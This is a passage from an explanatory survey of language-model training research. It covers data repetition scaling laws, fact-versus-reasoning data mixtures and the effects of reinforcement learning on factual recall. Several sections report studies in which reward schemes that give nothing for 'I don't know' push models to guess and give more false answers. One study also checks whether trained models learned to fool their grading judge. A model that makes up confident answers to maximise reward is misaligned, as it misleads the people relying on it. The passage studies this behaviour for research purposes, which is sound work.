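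In experiments with 32 invented people and 32 relations, mixtures of facts and reasoning examples beat either kind of data alone in every setting, and the best mixture for four-step questions had a larger share of facts than the best mixture for shorter ones. These experiments used only 1,024 facts, which even a small model can store. The best balance could be quite different for a model that has to learn millions of facts, because many of them would appear too rarely in training, whatever the reasoning examples contained.

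## Setting how often data are repeated

The size of a collection and its share of the training tokens determine how many times a model trains on it. For phi-4's synthetic text, this was 13.8 times. A developer may go through all of the training text several times, or may repeat only a small part of it and use the rest only once. Experiments on these two cases give very different results.

### Repeating all of the text

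The best-known rule is that about four passes over the same data do almost no harm. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

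They also fitted a formula for the falling value of repeated text. If a collection has U unique tokens and the model goes through it R more times after the first pass, the training is worth about

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes can be worth more than 16.

By this formula, extra passes eventually become useless but never harmful. Real models do get worse, and one of the team's own runs, with 44 passes, saw its loss rise partway through training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treat repetition as having a benefit and a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared each loss with the one they would expect from the same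 number of fresh tokens. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds

P × R × N/U

to the loss, where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the results. A model that is large for its data pays more for each extra pass. A more detailed fit showed that each pass also did more damage than the one before.

The formulas lead to different advice about spare computation. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, Lovelace and colleagues calculated the best model under each formula, then trained both models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

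| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, counting repeated text as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using slightly more of any extra computation for repeated passes over the data than for parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants for fresh text, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments instead of fitting them to their own. With refitted constants, the 2023 data also support larger models and fewer passes.

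Stronger weight decay makes repetition less harmful. Weight decay continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. Using ten times the standard amount reduced the constant P by about 70%, but also raised the loss of models that saw their text only once, so it helps only when a developer has little data and plenty of computation. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best model with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best model with the standard amount.

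Four passes is also too simple as a rule, because the limit depends on how long a model trains for its size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many fresh tokens would have produced the same improvement as a given amount of repetition. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

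2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. A small model that trains for a long time can therefore go well past four.

The order in which text is repeated also matters. Chai and Xiong compared showing a model each block of text several times in a row with going through the whole collection before repeating any block. Repeating blocks in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

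### Repeating a small part within fresh text

Web datasets still contain some repeated text after developers have searched for duplicates. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text, with a tenth of the tokens drawn from a small repeated pool. Performance suffered most when the pool was repeated an intermediate number of times. A model with 800 million parameters could perform like one about half its size, and its ability to copy passages from earlier in a text declined the most. But all the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller ones saw far more tokens per parameter.

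In June 2026, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues published a new version of the experiment, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, with training budgets that grow with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on already deduplicated educational web pages. Nine tenths of the tokens came from pages that the model saw once. The other tenth came from exact copies of a separate pool of pages, scattered at random through the training text. They varied only the repetition count, in some cases up to 20,000, so a higher count meant a smaller pool.

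For the largest model, the arithmetic runs as follows. At 20 tokens per parameter, 344 million parameters call for 6.9 billion training tokens, and a tenth of that is 690 million. The most damaging count was about 155, which gives a pool of

690 million / 155 ≈ 4.5 million tokens

The same 690 million tokens could instead consist of 69 million tokens seen ten times, or 230,000 tokens seen 3,000 times. Loss generally rose most at intermediate repeat counts and less towards either extreme, although at very high counts it often recovered only partly. A developer who knows only that a tenth of the tokens are duplicates therefore can't tell how much harm to expect.

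The worst number of copies fell as models grew. The model with 34 million parameters did worst with 1,400 copies of about 50,000 tokens. For the four smallest sizes, training for a quarter as long or up to four times as long barely changed the worst number. The researchers trained the largest model only at the standard length. In the fitted trend, the worst number is nearly inversely proportional to model size. Extending the trend to 7 billion parameters gives about 8 copies, which is common in practice. However, a model of that size is 20 times larger than any in the experiment, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula for exact predictions about very large models.

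To find out why the peak lies in the middle, the researchers studied a much simpler learner, a linear regression given only some of the factors behind each result. The effects of the missing factors look random. Over many fresh examples, coincidences tend to cancel out, but 155 copies of one example all contain the same coincidence, which then looks like a reliable pattern. When a large pool of examples is repeated only a few times, each coincidence has little weight. If the pool is tiny, the learner can fit it as a handful of exceptions without much effect on its other predictions. A medium-sized pool has a strong influence and is too large to fit as exceptions. Simulations of the regression produced the same kind of peak, so the effect need not depend on features specific to language models.

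### How a small rise in loss can waste a third of the compute

At the worst repetition counts, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated how much computation a model would need to reach the same loss with no repeated text. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of computation that repetition effectively wasted.

They fitted a curve to their six models without repetition,

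L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 / C^0.317

where C is the number of operations used in training. More computation can reduce only the second term, and it does so slowly. The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives a loss of 2.93, or 0.56 above the floor. With 67% of that computation, the part above the floor rises to 0.64 and the loss to 3.01. The total has risen by only 2.6%, although a third of the computation is gone. A model that repeats text and finishes with a loss 2.6% too high has therefore wasted about a third of its budget.

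At the worst repetition count, the damage was equivalent to losing 19% of the compute for the two smallest models and 33% for the largest. These percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak, because the curve is based on only six models, the researchers trained each configuration once, and a 1% error in the gap between the loss and its floor changes the estimated compute by about 3%. The researchers also measured only loss on unseen web pages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage was to knowledge and how much was to skill.

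### Repetition by subject

Developers usually repeat small, valued collections, such as mathematics or an encyclopedia, rather than a random sample of the web. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (August 2026), Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance tested four such collections separately. The unique text in a collection amounted to 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training tokens. The models went through it one to seven times, and fresh web pages made up the rest of the training data. Every model was trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter. The table shows how many passes gave the lowest loss on unseen text about the same subject.

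| Subject | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medicine | 3 to 4 |

The amount of unique text hardly affected the best number of passes. In these runs, though, each extra pass also increased the subject's share of the training data and left less room for web pages. Li and colleagues therefore ran another test that fixed each subject's total share and varied only how much of it was repeated. Four passes over a mathematics collection were nearly as good as one pass over a collection four times the size. With Wikipedia, two passes were slightly worse than one pass over a larger set of articles, and four were much worse.

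With the shares of mathematics and web pages fixed, loss on research papers and news stayed about the same whether the models were trained on the mathematics once, twice or four times. Any harm from this modest repetition was mostly confined to mathematics.

To explain the differences between subjects, Li and colleagues separate two effects of another pass over the data. It helps the model learn patterns that also occur in other text on the subject, but it also makes the model fit chance features of the training sample, which they call noise. At first the benefit is larger than the harm, but later there is little left to learn, and fitting the noise raises the loss on unseen text. The best number of passes is reached when the harm starts to exceed the benefit. For a simplified linear model, they proved that less noise either raises this number or leaves it unchanged.

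This fits the results for mathematics and Wikipedia, since many worked solutions share the same steps, while most facts in an encyclopedia article do not apply to other articles. In the experiments, subjects with lower loss tolerated more passes over the data (correlation −0.94), but four subjects are too few to show that predictability is the cause.

Chai and Xiong's results suggest the opposite for code. They trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on each of seven sources, and under heavy repetition the loss rose fastest on the sources with the most predictable words. After 16 passes, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Li and colleagues instead mixed the repeated text with web pages. This difference may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested it, so the ranking of code is unsettled.

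Mixing in other text seems to protect a model from the effects of repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found that models tolerate substantially more repetition of a scarce source when they train on it alongside general text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 800 million tokens of mathematics problems and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. When they added 50 million tokens of web text to each pass, the score peaked after about 30 passes. When they added 800 million, it peaked after about 175.

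Zuo and colleagues attribute the later peak to spacing, arguing that the model partly forgets each problem before training on it again. But the added web text also changed the mixture, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of spacing from that of the mixture. Adding only 50 million tokens of web text barely lengthened the gap between repeats, yet the model did far better than with no web text, so the mixture must matter too.

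Their result need not conflict with the finding that five or six passes are best for mathematics. Li and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and measured loss, while Zuo and colleagues let training continue and counted correct answers. A model can become worse at predicting the wording of unseen solutions and still get more of the answers right. Someone training a model mainly to solve problems may therefore stop too early if they rely on loss.

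### Why small trial runs mislead

Developers usually choose a mixture by testing several on short runs, but this can go badly wrong when one source is scarce. Suppose a developer has an encyclopedia of 100 million tokens and plans a training run of 10 billion, with a fifth of it from the encyclopedia. The model will go through the encyclopedia 20 times. In a trial one sixteenth as long, the same share comes to 125 million tokens, or 1.25 passes. An even larger share may look better in the trial, because the encyclopedia isn't repeated enough for the harm to appear.

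Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, propose shrinking the scarce source along with the run. In the example, the trial would use only 6.25 million tokens of the encyclopedia, and the model would still go through them 20 times. The team tested this by mixing about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web pages. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the error in estimating the best share of web pages was 85 percentage points with an ordinary trial one sixteenth as long as the full run, and 10 points with matched repetition.

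A single matched trial did worse than an ordinary one for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters (an error of 55 points against 25). For the largest model, a straight-line projection from ordinary trials at two lengths also came within 9 points, but the trials used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%.

Testing on a smaller model can also mislead. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) used a scarce source of 100 million tokens, which made up 80% of the training tokens. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes were better than 8 for a 50-million-parameter model. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats, with half the training. Using the best count from an 80-million-parameter model for the 520-million one raised its loss by 0.85 nats on medical text and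 2.49 on court opinions. They got better results by choosing three candidate counts from the trend across three small sizes and testing them on the larger model. On both collections, the three included the best count they had measured.

Li and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models tolerating slightly more passes, because their larger models also had more unique text. Chai and Xiong show that the harm from repeating a whole collection depends mainly on the number of extra passes multiplied by N/U, the same quantity as in Lovelace and colleagues' formula. This quantity rises when the model grows but the unique text doesn't. In their experiments with a billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to the model, the best number of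 passes over web pages stayed near four at every model size. A number of passes chosen on a small model is therefore reasonably safe for a larger one only if the scarce source grows too.

### Exact copies and restated facts

One of the biography experiments seems to contradict the results on partial repetition. In that experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens restated facts about the same 1,000 people, yet the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without those tokens. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiment, repeating only a tenth of the tokens wasted up to a third of the computation.

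The large difference in size between the two pools is part of the answer. In the biography example with 140 million junk texts, each of the 1,000 people would appear about 140,000 times, far more than the counts at which damage peaked in the web-page experiment. The details of all 1,000 people also come to only about 48,000 bits, so a model soon learns them and has little left to learn from them. Reproducing a pool of 4.5 million tokens of web text word for word would take about 19 million bits, at a loss of 2.93 nats per token.

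Even 19 million bits is only about 3% of what 344 million parameters could hold at 2 bits each. By this rough estimate, the memorised pages probably didn't harm the model just by using up its capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues' explanation, that copied coincidences distort what the model learns from the rest of the data, is more plausible.

The junk biographies and the copied web pages also differed in how much their wording varied. The biographies stated each fact in many ways, so memorising one sequence of words would not have been enough to predict the next version. The web pages were identical every time, so a model could lower its training loss by memorising their exact phrasing, which is little help with any other page.

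The experiments also measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the bits that a model stored about particular people, while Chudnovsky and colleagues measured average loss on unseen web pages. Average loss is a poor measure of stored facts, so it could rise even if the model stored just as many facts. Loss on unseen pages also does not measure how much a model remembers from the repeated pages.

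The advice to stop after three or four passes through Wikipedia has the same problem, because Li and colleagues chose that number by testing on articles the models had not seen. A developer who wants a model to recall facts from the repeated articles may need many more exposures, since the biography models needed hundreds. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, repeating the relevant Wikipedia articles improved recall, but restating their facts in varied ways worked far better. So a collection can be worth restating long after exact copies have stopped lowering the loss on unseen text.

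None of these experiments settles how much each difference matters. Researchers could test this by mixing useful biographies with a repeated pool, using exact copies in some runs and reworded ones in others, with the same range of repetition counts for both. Measuring stored facts as well as general loss would show whether the damage at middle counts extends to knowledge.

Rewording may also protect larger models less. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated how training on each of 1,000 web documents, and on their translations into Chinese, French and German, would change a model's parameters. In weak models, a document and its translation often produced changes no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, the changes were clearly more alike, so a translation acted more like a second copy. The team also found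 that close matches in meaning began to build up in a synthetic collection at about a tenth of the size at which they did in web text.

A developer who generates thousands of rewrites from one source may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of unique tokens. We can still only infer whether this does harm, because the models that Kazdan and colleagues could train were too small to treat translations as duplicates, so the team used exact copies instead. Rewrites that change the parameters in similar ways may even be useful when a model needs hundreds of exposures to a fact, since they reinforce it.

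## What reinforcement learning does to factual recall

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, and the developer chooses only the questions and how to score the answers. Studies of its effect on factual recall seem to contradict each other. In some, models recall far more facts after training, and in others they recall fewer or give more false answers.

### How a model makes its own training data

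The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that several of the experiments below also use. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how it works. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number. Each answer then gets an advantage A, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

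A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative, and advantages further from zero cause larger changes. GRPO also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The updated model generates the next batch of answers, which keeps the data on-policy.

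Suppose a developer asks a model who designed the fictional Harwick footbridge, and one of its four answers is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen Tarrant | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| A wrong name | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Another wrong name | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| A third wrong name | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

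If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every answer's score equals the average (1 or 0). Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, prove that if a model always gives the same wrong answer, training does not move it away from that answer.

When a model gets a question right 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no right answer. But a right answer has a strong effect when it does appear. If a share p of the group is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3.9 when one of the 16 answers is right and 0.26 when 15 are.

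In the basic method, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a false reasoning step as much as the correct answer that follows it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer made small models' reasoning less faithful, even when their answers were correct.

### Why the reward brings few new facts

In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026) describes the common argument that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient by comparison, because it provides one number at the end of a long rollout, often just marking the answer right or wrong. In DeepSeek's training, a rollout could run to 65,536 tokens.

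A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less if the model is guessing at a fact. If a model guesses someone's birthday at random from 365 dates, it will be right once in 365 tries, and each try will provide about 0.03 bits on average. Text that states the birthday provides all 8.5 bits at once, as much as about 300 guesses.

Rewards for mathematics contain even less factual information. They indicate only whether a solution worked, so a model could receive a million of them without getting any information about an unrelated fact, such as someone's birthday. *LoRA Without Regret* (Ericsson, 2025) summarises experiments that fit this account. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning worked as well when it trained only a very small set of added parameters as when it trained the whole model.

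This argument limits only how many facts reinforcement learning can add. The updates could still damage facts the model already stores, or make them much easier to retrieve. For example, if a model already writes the right answer once in a hundred attempts, a few rewards may make it the usual answer.

### Rewarding correct facts

In *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026), Yang and colleagues rewarded models for correct short answers to factual questions. The models answered without written reasoning, and a 72-billion-parameter model judged whether each answer was right. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

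| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches the scores only if SimpleQA is included. Without SimpleQA, the average is about 36%. There was no consistent gain on SimpleQA.

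Simpler methods improved recall less than reinforcement learning did. On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers left Llama at 29.5%, while repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own right answers raised its accuracy to 36.7%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models helped only slightly. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on the other sets, apart from SimpleQA.

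The same model judged answers in training and in testing, so the trained models might have learned to give wrong answers that it would accept. To check this, the researchers compared its judgments with people's on 200 answers. Agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after, and the judge never accepted an answer that people had rejected. When the reward instead required an exact match with the reference answer, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions reached only 32.1%, because many correct answers were worded differently and received no reward.

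A change in answer format can easily look like a gain in recall. In an experiment with written reasoning, Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on TriviaQA questions. Its score rose by 27.1 points when only exact matches counted, but by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%, when another model first extracted the answer from the response. The model had evidently learned to answer more concisely as well as more accurately. By the second measure, it also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, but its rise from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA was too small to rule out chance.

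### Facts that the models had already stored

Yang and colleagues' models could not have learned the test answers from the reward, because the training and test questions shared no facts. The models must have retrieved stored facts more reliably or become better at guessing. To investigate, the researchers measured pass@k on Natural Questions, which is the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

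With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, most of the difference had disappeared. The original models could therefore already produce most of these answers, though rarely, and training made those answers more likely.

The researchers also looked at test questions where the original models' most likely answer was wrong. Training corrected more of these when the right answer had appeared more often among 128 sampled answers to each question. It corrected about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65.

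The most useful training questions were those the models had seemed unable to answer. Yang and colleagues grouped the questions by how often the original model answered them correctly in 128 attempts, then trained a separate model on the same number of questions from each group.

| Right answers in 128 attempts | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

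The questions with no right answers made up about 18% of the full training set. Training on them alone recovered 83% of the gain, but this doesn't mean they caused 83% of it, because the three percentages add up to far more than 100%.

Easy questions produce many groups in which every answer is right, so the models learn little from them. Hard questions usually produce all-wrong groups, but as training continues, a right answer sometimes appears, gets a large advantage and becomes more likely to appear again. The average reward on these hard questions started near zero and rose steadily. Some of the first right answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the models slowly learned new facts from the reward. The improvement on other questions suggests that the models also got better at retrieving facts in general.

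Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional right answer to reward. On SimpleQA, the original models were right about 5% of the time or less, and Yang and colleagues attribute the failure there to the lack of rewards. Another likely reason is that such small models never stored most of those obscure facts, so they had little to retrieve.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this account in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* by training models on facts the models had probably never seen. For training, they chose PopQA questions that the model got wrong three times and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large body of text. The model had also got the test questions wrong three times, but these were about facts that appeared often in the text, and they covered different kinds of relationship from the training questions.

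Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from zero to 10.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and to 7.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions raised it to only 1.0% and 0.6%, respectively. The division into seen and unseen facts is approximate because it relies on a body of text that stands in for Qwen's actual training data.

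Most of the gain came from training on fresh answers from the current model. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a fixed set of its own correct answers gave 2.4%, while generating new answers throughout training gave 9.6%, about the same as GRPO. This suggests that penalizing wrong answers adds little. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, repeated fine-tuning on correct answers gave Llama only about two fifths of the gain from GRPO on Natural Questions, so it is still unclear how much learning from wrong answers helps.

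### Results for larger models

Yang and colleagues found similar gains in larger models. On Natural Questions, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.6% to 49.6%, and a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion improved from 31.4% to 43.6%.

The evidence for still larger models comes from comparing finished versions, which can differ in more than reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with chat versions from the same families. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 51% on PopQA, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V3. On a multiple-choice test of medical codes, R1 scored 78% and V3 scored 54%. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2.5, a more recent model, also recalled more than its chat version, but the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 tied on PopQA.

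The chat models already contained much of the knowledge they appeared to lack. When prompted to work through related facts before answering, DeepSeek-V3 matched R1 on PopQA at 57%, and the gap on medical codes shrank to 7.5 points.

### Lower recall after reinforcement learning alone

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, trained mainly on tasks such as mathematics and code, with earlier or non-reasoning versions of the same models. The effect on recall seemed to depend on which training stages a model had gone through.

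| Model | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero, 7B | Reinforcement learning alone | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning alone | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Fine-tuning first | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning first | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
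| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning first | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning first | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |

Yao and colleagues tested five models that had only been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The average of the two scores fell for all five of these too, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

Forgotten facts are unlikely to be the main cause of MiMo's 30-point drop. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone more often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Yao and colleagues also examined how much training had changed the parameters and concluded that forgetting was not a sufficient explanation. Comparing pass@k before and after training would be a better check.

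The two groups of models also came from different developers and differed in much besides fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning, is a strong counterexample. Guo and colleagues report that it answered 30.3% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 30.1% for the finished R1 and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3. They don't give the base model's score, so the change during training is unknown, but the model's factual recall clearly did not collapse as MiMo's did.

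Intermediate versions of R1 show the effect of each training stage more clearly. One version, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of reasoning, scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 28.2%. A later version, fine-tuned on a broader collection, scored 24.9% before the final round of reinforcement learning and 30.1% after it. That round lowered the score on a Chinese version of the test from 66.9% to 63.7%. It also rewarded harmlessness, which may have led the model to decline more questions.

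Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee better recall, and it can make recall worse. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of facts the models already knew and facts they didn't. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new ones, but remained stable when the training data contained only known facts. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward introduces few new facts, so it should be less likely to cause this kind of damage.

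### When declining earns nothing

A model can give more false answers without forgetting anything if it stops declining questions. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns d. If the chance of being right is p, guessing earns more on average than declining whenever p is greater than d. The usual reward sets d at 0, so guessing never earns less on average than declining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

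Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined 8%. The other three models declined at most 1%.

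The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. To make them, they had another model alter the original problems, for example by leaving out where a run of consecutive numbers starts. The same Qwen model now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%.

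The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but it declined most of the unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. The answerable test questions were all in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

Other experiments changed the reward for admitting uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes raising it from −0.5 to 0.3 on a multiple-choice medical test. A Granite model with 2 billion parameters went from never declining to answer to always declining. At the highest reward, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

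The method failed on open-ended questions because the original model so rarely answered "I don't know" that there were almost no such answers to reward. Reinforcement learning can make "I don't know" more common only if it already appears in some of the sampled answers, and the same is true of a rare fact.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), "I don't know" received the same reward as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Across all the questions, it answered about 18% correctly, slightly fewer than before training, and 27% incorrectly, far fewer than before. Declining every question would have earned the full reward, so a developer who uses this scheme needs to watch for excessive refusals.

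Supervised fine-tuning can also restore refusals, but it may make the model refuse too many answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that in tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning gave the strongest refusals on unanswerable questions but also the most refusals of answerable ones among the trained versions. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance between refusing unanswerable questions and responding to answerable ones.

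### Opposite findings about the same models

Studies on both sides of the disagreement tested DeepSeek-R1. Yao and colleagues found that it answered more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3, while Li and Ng found that it gave more false answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open debate whether models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce more false answers.

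Both results can be right, because the studies used different tests. Yao and colleagues counted correct answers on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; HalluQA, a similar Chinese test; and a part of HaluEval in which the model picks the correct answer from two options. A model could recall more obscure facts and still reason its way to the wrong choice. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps.

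Their broader comparison covered six pairs of models, and the reasoning model gave more false answers in every pair. This is also weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems, because in four of the pairs the reasoning model had been fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning instead of being trained by large-scale reinforcement learning.

Recall and false answers can rise together, as they did between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its successor, o3. OpenAI tested both models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and Willison (2025) quotes the results. The last column assumes that both scores are percentages of all questions.

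| Model | Right | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |

o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also more false ones, so a study could find better recall or lower reliability depending on which it counted. On the same assumption, o3 was wrong on 36% of the questions it attempted, compared with 25% for o1. Some of that increase may come from o3 attempting harder questions that o1 declined. OpenAI's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the two models may differ in other ways.

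Differences in training explain more of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues started with models that could already follow instructions and rewarded them for correct facts. The models that lost most in Yao and colleagues' tests started from base models and learned mainly from rewards for mathematics or code. Because the studies differed in both the reward and the starting model, they can't show how much each contributed. R1-Zero's high score suggests that model size or the details of training matter too.

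A developer who mainly wants to improve a model's mathematics could mix some factual questions and some unanswerable problems into the reinforcement learning data. The experiments above tested these separately, and the unanswerable problems slightly lowered mathematics scores, so starting with a small share of each would be sensible. The developer could count correct, wrong and declined answers before and after training to see whether the mixture improved recall or only made the model guess more often.

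## Limiting forgetting when training on narrow tasks

Training on a narrow task might damage other abilities besides factual recall. A model trained heavily on mathematics, for example, could also get worse at following instructions or writing code. Developers now use a lot of narrow data. Recordings of AI agents at work make up a tenth of the 500-billion-token NVIDIA mixture described in the opening section. The controlled experiments on forgetting are small fine-tuning runs by comparison, so we can learn more from them about which kinds of narrow data cause damage than about how much a model can train on without damage.

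### Equal gains with different losses

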